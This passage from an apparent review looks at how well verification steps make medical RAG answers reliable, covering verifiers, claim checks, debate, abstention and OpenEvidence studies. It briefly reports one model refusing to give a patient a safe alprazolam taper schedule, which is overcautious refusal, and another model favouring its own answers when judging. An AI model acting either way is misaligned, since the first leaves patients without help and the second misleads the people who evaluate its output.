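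If the third round fails too, the second model answers from internal knowledge, so the guarantee that answers come from verified evidence fails for the questions whose evidence is hardest to find. Unless the program labels these answers, a doctor cannot tell them from the verified ones.

Ning and colleagues do not report how often the fallback happens, but it could be often. To find cases where the passages were sufficient, they used a separate entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. On MedMCQA, their verifier's rate of refusing despite sufficient evidence was 49%, although another search might still have found evidence it accepted. The guarantee is also weak when the check succeeds, because the rate of reasoning that did not follow from the cited passages was 43% on MedQA.

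The fallback makes sense in an exam because a wrong guess isn't penalized. A hospital could replace it with a refusal to answer, which would restore the guarantee, but a verifier that rejects so much good evidence might leave too many questions unanswered.

The ablation separates the repeated search from the verifier's training. The table gives average accuracy on MedMCQA, MedQA and the MMLU medical subsets.

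| System | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with step-by-step reasoning | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Standard RAG | 61.0 | 69.9 |
| Untrained verifier, one search | 59.7 | 68.7 |
| Untrained verifier, up to three searches | 60.6 | 70.0 |
| Trained verifier, one search | 62.0 | 71.3 |
| Trained verifier, up to three searches | 64.1 | 72.6 |

With an untrained verifier, the whole loop did about as well as standard RAG. Training the verifier added 3.5 points for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen. Repeated search added 2.1 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen with the trained verifier, and about 1 point with the untrained one. Most of the gain came from training the verifier, and asking a model of this size to check its evidence was not enough without that training.

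It is less clear what the verifier learned in training. Its training set had more than 17,000 examples of good and bad reasoning, built from the training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA, two of the three test exams. GPT-4 wrote the good reasoning, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4's medical knowledge. Ning and colleagues also accepted GPT-4's reasoning as verified if another model reached the correct exam answer from it, which does not show that the passages supported the reasoning. But accuracy on MMLU, the third exam, also rose by 2 to 3 points over standard RAG, so familiarity with the other two exams does not fully explain the gain.

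MedTrust-RAG is the only one of these systems tested on exam questions alone. All the questions came with answer options, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle the doctor's open question about apixaban.

Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-MedRAG*, let the model answer first and then test its reasons. DeepSeek writes an answer with a rationale, and a small entailment model compares each statement in the rationale with every retrieved passage. A statement counts as supported if the entailment model's confidence in the best match is above 0.5. The program accepts the answer if

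$$S=\frac{\text{supported statements}}{\text{all statements}}\geq 0.7$$

and otherwise adds the unsupported statements to the query and tries again. This rule lets some errors through. A rationale with four statements passes even if one of them has no support, and that one could be the age limit for apixaban. The rule also treats a statement that the passages contradict in the same way as one they don't mention.

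The test used 1,000 questions from MedQA, which has exam questions, and PubMedQA, which has questions about the research literature. With the check, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on MedQA and from 69.1% to 79.8% on PubMedQA. The gain could come from searching and answering a second time, but not from a better first search, because both versions used the same retrievers. Using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge instead of the entailment model gave almost the same accuracy, and Ryan and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the repetition. A run that searched twice for every question, regardless of the judge's verdict, would show whether the judge contributes anything.

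Other results make the study hard to trust. On MedQA, DeepSeek scored 42% with BM25, 43% with an embedding retriever and 80% with the two lists merged. Merging two lists is very unlikely to nearly double accuracy, and a model like DeepSeek should score well over 43% without any passages. Something probably went wrong in the runs with a single retriever. Ryan and colleagues did not test DeepSeek without retrieval, which might have revealed the problem. In their round-by-round results, accuracy after the second round was 86.1% on MedQA and 83.3% on PubMedQA, both higher than the final scores in the main comparison.

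### Checks on a finished answer

Other systems check the answer after the model has written it. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) show the reader the result of this check and leave the answer unchanged. They trained a version of the small model Mistral-7B to cite its sources. It writes an answer from ten PubMed abstracts and gives an abstract's number after each claim. A classifier then compares each claim with the abstract it cites. Supported claims appear in green, contradicted ones in red and claims without a reference in gray. When the reader points at a sentence, the closest-matching sentence from the abstract appears beside it, so a doctor may not have to read the whole abstract.

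The check adds colored labels but does not change the answer, so it cannot make the answer more accurate. Any benefit depends on how readers respond to the labels, which Košprdić and colleagues did not test. The red label would matter most to a doctor but is the least reliable, because the classifier is poor at detecting contradictions.

The test of the full system, on 178 literature questions from BioASQ, mainly shows the effect of retrieval. GPT-4 Turbo judged that the answers reached the same conclusion as the reference 81% of the time when the model received abstracts selected by experts, and 71% of the time when it used the system's own search. With the system's own search, the answers contained on average only 68% of the information in the reference answers. An answer could therefore be marked green throughout and still omit about a third of the information in the reference answer.

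Košprdić and colleagues also report fewer invented citations, which they achieved by training Mistral-7B to cite sources rather than by checking its answers. Across 908 questions, the training reduced invented PubMed IDs from 26 to 3 and answers without any reference from 165 to 5.

Masimov and colleagues also rewrite the answer, as in the apixaban example. Their study shows most clearly what a check does to an answer, because they reviewed every flagged claim by hand. Without any documents, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines. Of these, 100 describe a patient from a published case report, and 60 are about specific facts such as thresholds. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into claims and checked them. Running each of four retrieval setups three times produced 1,920 final answers.

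On the first pass, the checker flagged 606 claims, and 284 of them were false. Many errors recurred across runs and setups, so the 284 false claims came from 59 distinct errors. The most common kind was a wrong number, such as the age limit for apixaban, which accounted for 25 of the 59. After correction, 49 false claims remained, in 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%).

The number of false claims fell from 284 to 49. This is a large drop, of 83%, but it leaves out every false claim that the checker accepted. Masimov and colleagues report a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude because they compare 284 claims with 32 answers.

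To estimate how many false claims the checker accepted, a physician judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The result implies that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were false (95% confidence interval 95 to 963). If all of these stayed in the answers, the total number of false claims fell from about 736 to about 501, a reduction of roughly a third (19% to 62% across the confidence interval).

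Correction also introduced 17 of the 49 false claims in the final answers. In some cases, the checker rejected a true claim, and GPT-5.4 replaced it with a false one because its instructions were to fix the problem. In others, the rewrite only made a claim vaguer until the checker no longer rejected it. This happened to 8 of the 59 distinct errors, while 38 were fully corrected. The loop ended with no refuted claims in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the setup, but the checker could still have missed false claims in those answers.

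The study's main gap is that GPT-5.4 never received the guideline passages before answering. Standard RAG might have prevented many of the same errors with a single call. The study therefore shows that checking improves on an unaided draft, but not that it is better than standard RAG.

The four retrieval setups used the same drafts and the same checker, so the differences in their results show how much the check depends on the search. Storing each recommendation as a separate passage and searching only the relevant section of the guideline raised the number of distinct errors caught from 42 to 47 out of 59. In practice, though, the program would have to know which section was relevant. Each final answer cost less than 2 cents, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

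A claim can also match a guideline that is no longer current. In the cardiology study, 37 of the 606 flagged claims followed a different version of the guideline from the one in the index. The checker could flag them only because the index held the intended version. *SentryLine* (2026) describes a system for breast and prostate cancer guidelines that, before showing an answer, checks whether the evidence supports it and whether it is up to date. Its test set of 405 clinician-annotated conversations includes questions about how recommendations change over time.

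### Checks that settle a disagreement

Checking an answer against passages works only if the passages are right, and sources often disagree. CLEAR, which Wang and colleagues built to settle such conflicts, writes three separate answers, one from the model's internal knowledge, one from a local collection of medical texts and one from a web search. The model then compares the answers and their evidence, and either chooses one or searches again.

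When the web answer contradicts the other two, the system uses those two by default. The web answer can replace them only if the search found good enough sources and a targeted follow-up search clearly supports it. For example, if a new guideline had changed the criteria for reducing the apixaban dose, the web answer might be the only correct one, but it would still have to meet both conditions to reach the doctor.

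Wang and colleagues tested each source separately with OpenAI's o3-mini. NEJM-QA contains questions from specialty board exams.

| Questions | Internal knowledge | Local texts | Web search | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.4 | 92.1 | 87.8 | 92.7 |
| PubMedQA | 79.4 | 82.0 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| NEJM-QA | 84.1 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| All | 87.5 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 88.3 |

o3-mini scored more than 4 points lower when it relied on web search alone, and CLEAR avoided that loss. But CLEAR scored less than 1 point higher than the model alone, a gain of about 21 of 2,428 questions. Wang and colleagues did not compare CLEAR with a simple vote among three answers from the model alone, which might have done as well with less work.

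The smaller Qwen-3.5-9B gained much more, rising from 72.2% to 80.0% on MedQA and from 66.6% to 73.7% on NEJM-QA. Some of this gain may have come from GPT-4o, which ran the web searches. On the 126 NEJM-QA questions about internal medicine, CLEAR answered 14 more questions correctly than Qwen alone when GPT-4o did the searching, but only 5 more with Tavily, another search service. Web search alone accounted for 1 of those 5, which leaves about 4 for the rest of the system. (Qwen's score without documents also differed by 3 questions between the two experiments, so these numbers are rough.)

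The follow-up search seems to help a little. Without it, Qwen answered about 22 fewer questions correctly across the three datasets. But only 12 of the 123 follow-up searches led to a revised answer, so the rest of the gain must have come from keeping answers the system would otherwise have changed, or from chance.

Unlike MedTrust-RAG, CLEAR was also tested on open-ended questions, with mixed results. On MedRBench, where the model must give a diagnosis or treatment for cases from published reports, CLEAR raised o3-mini's score from 71.3 to 82.4. But the web search found the original report for 60% of the diagnosis questions and 75% of the treatment questions, so much of this gain probably comes from retrieval. On the hard part of HealthBench, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.24 and raised Qwen's from 0.32 to 0.34. For both models, a variant with more searching scored the same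 as the model alone to four decimal places, so it may have returned the model's own answers.

Another way to settle a disagreement is to have models debate it. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to find errors in clinical notes where one term has been swapped for another, such as "atrial flutter" for "atrial fibrillation", which a spell-checker would miss. Like question answering, this task requires deciding whether a medical statement fits the evidence.

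One model argues from Mayo Clinic pages and another from WebMD, so that they don't both rely on the same misleading passage. If they disagree, each responds to the other's argument. A third model then judges the debate using the arguments and the passages from both sites, but not the note itself. Fixed rules can then overturn the judge's decision. For example, one rule marks a note as correct if neither debater has named both the wrong term and the right one.

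The table shows the results for GPT-4o with worked examples in the prompt. Experts had inserted errors into 311 of the 597 notes.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of errors found | Share of flagged notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, Mayo Clinic passages | 57.3% | 28.0% | 73.7% |
| One model, WebMD passages | 59.0% | 29.9% | 77.5% |
| Debate without passages | 55.9% | 80.2% | 55.4% |
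| BLUEmed | 69.1% | 63.9% | 73.3% |

Debate without passages was not much better than flagging every note, which would give an accuracy of 52%. BLUEmed was 13 points more accurate than debate alone and 10 points more accurate than the better of the two single models. It still missed more than a third of the errors and flagged about a quarter of the correct notes.

You and colleagues attribute the gain to combining debate with retrieval, but the rules may also have contributed. Most of the rules can only mark a note as correct, and BLUEmed flagged far fewer correct notes than debate alone did. They did not test the system without the rules. BLUEmed also makes four to six model calls per note, and the single models did not get the same number of attempts. In experiments by Riccio and colleagues, a panel of simulated specialists did no better than one model with the same kind of retrieval, so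 extra discussion does not reliably help.

Changing the model or the prompt had a large effect. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 61.5%, almost 8 points below the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 69.2% without worked examples in the prompt and 53.9% with them. A hospital that uses a check like this would have to retest it whenever it changed the model or the prompt, even if the new model was better at answering medical questions.

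## How accurate the checking modules are

A checker can accept a false claim or flag a true one. Because most claims in a medical answer are true, false alarms can outnumber the real errors the checker finds, even if it flags only a small share of true claims.

### What an imperfect checker achieves

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of claims are false, and that a checker flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It would sort 1,000 claims as follows:

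| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are right. If a share $\pi$ of claims is false, and the checker flags a share $s$ of the false claims and $f$ of the true ones, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

The share of flags that are correct falls as the answering model improves. If only 1% of claims were false, 7% of the same checker's flags would be correct, and doctors would probably learn to ignore them.

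The effect on whole answers looks better. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has a $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of containing at least one false claim. If the program corrects every false claim it flags and leaves the true ones unchanged, 1% of claims are still false, and the chance falls to $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%.

Both percentages assume that errors occur, and are caught, independently of one another. In practice, errors cluster, because a model that misreads a case may make several false claims about it. If a quarter of answers contain four false claims each and the rest contain none, 5% of claims are still false. But the checker would lower the share of answers with an error only from 25% to 15%, because it has to catch all four false claims to make an answer error-free.

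The 18% also assumes that rewriting never makes a correct claim false. In the cardiology guideline study by Masimov and colleagues, 15 of 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected became false after rewriting. If rewriting made the same share (20%) of wrongly flagged claims false here, 44% of the 20-claim answers would contain an error.

### When the checker shares the model's mistakes

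The checker may have learned the same wrong fact as the answering model, for example that the apixaban dose should be reduced at age 75. Suppose half of the false claims come from these shared errors and the checker catches only 20% of them. Its overall catch rate then drops from 80% to 50%, and the chance that a 20-claim answer still contains an error after checking rises from 18% to 40%.

Different language models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based checker may therefore approve errors that GPT models tend to make.

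A model may also favor its own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and medical specialists compared the same pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, and its ranking of the systems correlated at −0.20 with the specialists' ranking, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Such a preference could come from style as well as from errors the model makes both when answering and when judging.

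Giving the checker documents should help, because it can then compare a claim with a text instead of its own memory. Masimov and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they showed GPT-5.4 guideline passages, it rejected 234 of 284 false claims from answers it had written without them. However, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had already caught these errors with the same passages, so they were probably the easy ones.

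Two checkers can make the same mistakes even when both have the documents. GPT-5.4 also rejected 48% of the correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected, but only 4% of a sample of claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. Both models had the same instructions and passages, whose wording presumably misled both. Acting only on claims that both models reject would raise the share of flags that are right from 47% to 61%, but would also drop 18% of the real errors.

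### Error rates and stability in the cardiology study

Masimov and colleagues' counts imply that about 4.9% of the checked claims were false, which happens to match the illustration. The checker caught about 39% of the false claims, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 75% because the sample of accepted claims was small. It also flagged about 2.3% of the true claims.

The real checker therefore raised far fewer false alarms than the illustrative one but missed far more errors. At these rates, the chance of at least one error in a 20-claim answer would fall only from 64% to about 46%, even if rewriting fixed every error the checker caught and introduced no new ones.

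The results also varied between runs. Depending on the retrieval setup, a single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the check three times when catching as many errors as possible is important.

That advice may not help much with a single answer. Each run appears to have started from a newly written answer, so an error found in only one run may have been absent from the other two answers. Running the check three times on the one answer a doctor sees could find fewer additional errors than these figures suggest.

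Agreement between the four retrieval setups is more useful, because within each run all four checked the same answer. Of the distinct claims flagged with all four setups, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged with only one. A program could use this agreement to decide which flags a doctor should see first.

### The size of the claim, its context and repeated searches

Splitting an answer into the smallest possible claims can hide errors. For example, "Apixaban needs no routine INR checks because the kidneys clear part of it" is wrong, although both halves are true. A module that checks each half separately would accept both and miss the false causal link between them.

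In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger units work better than single claims. They took 276 answers from a review by Kim and colleagues, in which experts had labeled 5,755 single claims as true or false. Annotators then grouped these claims into 2,524 "snippets" that keep related clauses together, such as those giving a laboratory value and its normal range.

The main score combines the share of flags that are right, $P$, with the share of false units caught, $R$:

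$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Annotators labeled 13.6% of the snippets false, so flagging every snippet would score 0.24. The illustrative checker would score 0.66.

The table shows the scores of two models on the largest subset, which has 180 answers. The models received each unit either alone or with the question and the full answer, and judged it from internal knowledge, without documents.

| Checker | Single claim alone | Snippet alone | Single claim with context | Snippet with context |
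|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The best of these scores is well below the illustrative checker's. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because Kim and colleagues' experts often disagreed about which statements were false.

Snippets scored higher than single claims when the checker saw each unit alone, but part of this gain may come from a larger share of false units among the snippets. $F_1$ rises with that share even if the checker gets no better, and only 6.5% to 10% of the single claims were false, depending on the type of question. The illustrative checker would score 0.49 to 0.59 on the single claims and 0.66 on the snippets.

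Iqbal and colleagues also tested two other datasets, scoring whole answers, which avoids this problem. With the same grouping method, GPT-5.4 gained 0.026 on one and nothing on the other. They point out that these texts are mostly one sentence long, which leaves little to group.

Context mattered more than grouping for GPT-5.4. It scored highest when given the question and full answer, and the size of the unit then made no difference. For GPT-4o, context lowered the score on snippets here, and on both kinds of unit in the two smaller subsets. A developer would need to test the effect of context with the model that will do the checking.

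Searching for evidence barely improved GPT-5.4's score on the 45 test answers, from 0.491 with a single call and no search to 0.497 with up to five rounds of web and PubMed searches. Keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 90% raised the score to 0.552 but left 39% of the snippets without a verdict, so a clinician would have to check three or four snippets per answer. The single call gave no confidence rating, so the study doesn't show whether this improvement required the searches.

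### What a keyword search and a single judge can miss

A checker may also reject a true claim because the search failed to find the evidence. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example. Three OpenAI models assessed 97 clinical trials for risk of bias by reading each trial report and answering standard questions, such as whether patients were truly randomly assigned to treatments. For each answer, BM25 then fetched five passages from the report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer and its explanation.

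When similar answers, such as "yes" and "probably yes", were counted as the same, the models' answers matched the human reviewers' 78% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of bias. But the judge found support for only 60% to 65% of the answers, and Liang and colleagues count the rest as hallucinations.

The label "hallucination" is too strong, because the paper's own tests show that the result depends on the checker. The share of supported answers rose steadily as the number of passages increased from one to three to five, so some "hallucinations" were answers whose evidence the keyword search had missed. Some correct answers may also have no supporting passage, for example when the right answer is that the report gives no information.

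The verdicts also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-3.5 labelled many more answers "out of scope" than GPT-5, which usually gave those answers a definite verdict. Liang and colleagues did not compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same passages, and GPT-5 judged its own answers as well as those of the other two models.

When Liang and colleagues limited how much GPT-5 could reason before answering, its accuracy fell from 90% to 78%, and the share of supported answers also fell, from 66% to 56%. This measure may therefore be good enough to compare systems, but it is too unreliable to reject individual claims. Liang and colleagues suggest sending unsupported claims to an expert, who would then have to review more than a third of the answers.

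### Comparisons with clinicians

Automated checkers agree best with people when they only have to decide whether a given passage supports a given claim. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged 200 pairs of claims and references, and its agreement with the majority view of three senior medical experts had a kappa of 0.79. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek model agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 89% of 70 pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91%. Both tests supplied the passage, so they don't account for searches that fail to find the right one.

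Results are less consistent when the task requires clinical judgment. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared models with physicians on five grading tasks, and no general model matched the physicians on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, agreement with physicians was 68% for Gemini but 28% to 30% for Claude and GPT-5.

Checkers can be too strict or too lenient. *MedFact* found that models often flagged correct Chinese medical texts as wrong, and that extra computation and discussion among several models made this worse. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether answers expressed enough uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians.

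Using several checkers has sometimes helped. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, the share of hallucinations accepted fell as more models checked each fact. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, requiring all four models to agree barely improved agreement with the stricter clinician, giving a kappa of 0.56 compared with 0.55 for the best single model. The test had only 50 items, but the models making the same mistakes would also explain the result.

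Models also rarely decline to judge an answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with physicians almost as closely as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.69, against 0.71). Physicians declined to judge more often as questions became harder, but seven of the nine models declined in at most 0.5% of cases. A system that involves a clinician only when the checking model declines would therefore rarely involve one.

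### Errors that a claim check cannot detect

A claim check's inability to find omissions is a serious limitation. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. It found that omissions caused more than 80% of severe errors, so even a perfect claim check would have missed most of these errors.

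Finding omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts for each hospital case, and several models voted on whether a summary included them. Their vote agreed with the majority view of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. So models can detect omissions well when they have such a list, but for a doctor's new question, someone or something would first have to write one.

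A grader can also miss omissions because of its instructions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has ten days of alprazolam left and whose new psychiatrist cannot see them for six weeks. Stopping this sedative suddenly can cause seizures, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose.

Across the benchmark, a detailed automated evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 responses, but a simpler automated judge found none in 87% of them. Two physicians who used the simpler judge's instructions agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore blames the instructions, which cap the severity score of a refusal that refers the patient to usable help. A better model with the same instructions would probably miss the same omissions. However, the 87% measures disagreement between two automated evaluations,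 so the simpler judge wasn't necessarily wrong each time.

A claim that is true in general can also be wrong for a particular patient. For example, the usual apixaban dose is wrong for someone who meets two of the criteria for reducing it. To detect this, the checker would need the patient's record as well as the guideline.

Iqbal and colleagues labeled each snippet twice, once as a general statement and once for the specific patient or question. The labels differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. The overall rates of "false" labels imply that only about 23 of these were true in general but wrong in context, and the rest were the reverse. However, most of the patients came from exam cases, and real records may offer more chances to misapply a rule. The six annotators also found the patient-specific judgment harder, with a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.66 for general correctness.

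Finally, a claim check would pass an answer that accurately repeats a bad source, such as the incorrect web pages that Han and colleagues gave to models. Detecting such an error requires checking the source itself.

### Declining to answer and referring to a clinician

A system that cannot correct its doubtful answers can withhold them. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right and withholds 20 answers. If 12 of the withheld answers are wrong, coverage is 80% and risk falls from 20% to 10%. If it withholds 20 answers at random, risk stays at about 20%, so the doctor gets fewer answers with no gain in accuracy.

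*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage, because a system could otherwise look safer just by answering fewer questions.

Withholding every answer with a flagged claim would be far too strict. The illustrative checker flags 13.5% of claims, so only 5% of 20-claim answers ($0.865^{20}$) would have no flags. About 21% of those unflagged answers would still contain a false claim.

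Abstaining based on the model's confidence works better when the evidence is good. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested this on PubMedQA and a set of scientific claims, and withholding the least confident answers often halved the risk. The trade-off between coverage and risk was similar across models.

Confidence is a poor guide when the evidence is misleading, so Han and colleagues combined the model's confidence $c$ with a separate detector's estimate $r$ of the chance that the answer was confidently wrong:

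$$s=(1-\alpha)\,c-\alpha\,r$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the system answered only the questions with the highest scores. When models had only an incorrect page, accuracy was 7 points higher than with confidence alone when the system answered 75% of the questions, and 33 points higher when it answered 25%. But even at 25%, roughly a quarter of its answers were wrong. The detector also used the text of the questions, and the dataset has only 81 distinct ones, so it may have recognized some from its training.

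A model should also abstain when the question leaves out essential information. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) removed key details from exam questions and found that even accurate models often failed to abstain. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little.

They report that adding an explicit option to abstain had a much larger effect than removing information. Part of this effect comes from the test's design, because a model can't abstain without that option. They also measured uncertainty as the number of answer options a model needed to be 90% sure of including the correct one, and adding an option can by itself increase that number. Including an option to abstain is still sensible in practice, because models usually give an answer when the prompt requires one.

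A system can also withhold single claims instead of the whole answer. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested such a system, which chose the right action in 90% of test cases. But the labels were approximate, and the paper doesn't claim that the result would hold for new clinical sources. Removing a claim can also create a misleading omission. If the system deletes a doubtful sentence about reducing the apixaban dose, the remaining answer may suggest that no reduction is ever necessary.

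A doubtful claim could instead go to a clinician, and disagreement between two checkers may help to choose which claims to send. In the cardiology study, the physician found errors in 3 of 11 accepted claims that the second model disputed, and in 2 of 89 that it did not dispute. The second model disputed about 4% of accepted claims, so reviewing only those would find roughly a third of the errors that the first checker missed. That estimate is based on only five errors, so a hospital would need a much larger sample before relying on it.

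## Evidence from tools that clinicians already use

Most of the systems discussed so far were research prototypes or models set up for a test. US clinicians have also adopted commercial tools in large numbers, above all OpenEvidence, which is free for verified health professionals and answers questions typed in ordinary language, with references. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) note in *OpenEvidence*, a product review from the University of Toronto, that the company's chief executive calls the tool a search engine, not an "answer engine", because it gives sources for every query. A competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, is made by the company behind the physicians' reference UpToDate.

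### Who uses OpenEvidence and what they ask

In October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use such a tool, OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it some 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for only 13.9%.

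*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary for doctors, reports that treatment was the largest category of physicians' questions, at 33.1%, and that 90% of users returned from one month to the next. The family doctor's question about warfarin and an antibiotic is therefore a more typical query than an exam vignette. According to the summary, most published evaluations cover diagnosis and exam questions, so the reliability of these tools for choosing a treatment or dose is largely unknown.

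Doctors also often asked about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay about the study, reports that between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Relative to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool most. A dermatologist might not notice that an answer about warfarin left out the INR checks, which a cardiologist would probably catch, so doctors may often be using the tool for questions where they are less able to spot an omission.

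The study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or patient outcomes. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. These interests matter less for a count of queries than for a test of accuracy. A language model sorted the queries by purpose and topic, so the percentages will include some misclassified queries.

### What error reports can and cannot show

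Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence selected questions about drug therapy. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the tool made dosing errors for a heart drug, including recommending a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health librarians, adds that the team's paper also reviewed the existing literature on OpenEvidence and looked closely at how the tool misdescribes its sources, a problem that earlier research had mostly overlooked.

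The two errors need different modules. Comparing the dose with a drug reference might have caught the heart-drug error. The miscarriage error is harder to catch, because a claim check could pass an accurate summary even if the study covered the wrong patients. To catch it, a module would have to compare the patients in the study with the patient in the question.

Reports like this are good evidence that a kind of error happens, and sometimes of how it happens. They cannot show how often it happens, because the researchers chose the questions, possibly expecting them to cause trouble. A hospital could use them to write test cases for its own system, but not to estimate its risk.

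Favorable case reports have the same limitation. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*, a report on one patient with 100 small bleeds in the brain, cites a study of five cases at the Mayo Clinic in which the tool performed about as well as physicians. A tool that fails in 45% of cases would still get five in a row right with probability $(1-0.45)^5 \approx 5\%$, so five good answers do not rule out a very high error rate.

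Rare errors are also hard to find, even when the total is large. If a third of the 270 million queries (about 90 million) were about treatment, and one in every 1,000 answers to them were wrong, there would be about 90,000 wrong answers. But a researcher who tried 100 random treatment questions would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors.

Pharmacy Times (2026) describes a small test in which OpenEvidence answered 95% of drug information queries correctly, with one inaccurate response, and ChatGPT answered 40% correctly. These figures imply 20 queries, so OpenEvidence's true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The gap between the two tools is too large to be chance, though it may not hold for newer versions of ChatGPT. Most of the errors were about what to do after a missed dose.

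At least one maker of clinical AI tools, Doximity, now sells a dose-verification tool. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that Doximity found this tool more accurate than general-use models. Doximity was testing its own product, and a comparison with other companies' models can't show how much the verification step adds. That would require testing Doximity's system with and without the step.

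### Citations, complex cases and local medicine

In focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, participants considered OpenEvidence trustworthy because it cites its sources and, in their view, does not hallucinate as ChatGPT does. They were mostly right that it does not invent references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that the tool gave for 150 standardized prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

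However, Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references support the claims. They also counted about 33 citations per prompt, far more than a doctor can read between two patients. The *JAMA* editorial that accompanied the usage study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the tool interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 early evaluations, most small or confined to a narrow field. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that a guideline answers, and retrieval also helped most with guideline questions in the research comparisons. In complex cases its accuracy varied, and it sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited correctly. It often reinforced clinicians' decisions instead of changing them. This is harmless if the decisions were right, but a tool that mostly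 confirms clinicians' decisions won't prevent many mistakes.

*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of the recent small studies, tested whether the tool adapts to where a patient lives. In June and July 2025, 11 clinicians in six countries asked it about ten common conditions, stating their institution and country in each prompt. The clinicians, who were also the study's authors, rated accuracy in the top two of five categories in 88% of 80 evaluations, but comprehensiveness in only 73%.

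For a child with a fever in Kenya, the tool did not list malaria among the possible diagnoses. Most references came from the United States and none from the Global South, even when the prompt named the country. US clinicians also rated the management plans as closer to their guidelines than clinicians elsewhere did, but this comparison is weak because it includes only three US clinicians and 21 US ratings. A retrieval module that ranked local guidelines higher might fix this, if the index contained them. A filter that only removed irrelevant passages would not help, because the American passages about fever in children are relevant to the question.

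### A perfect exam score

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA. The company released three new models for clinicians at the same time.

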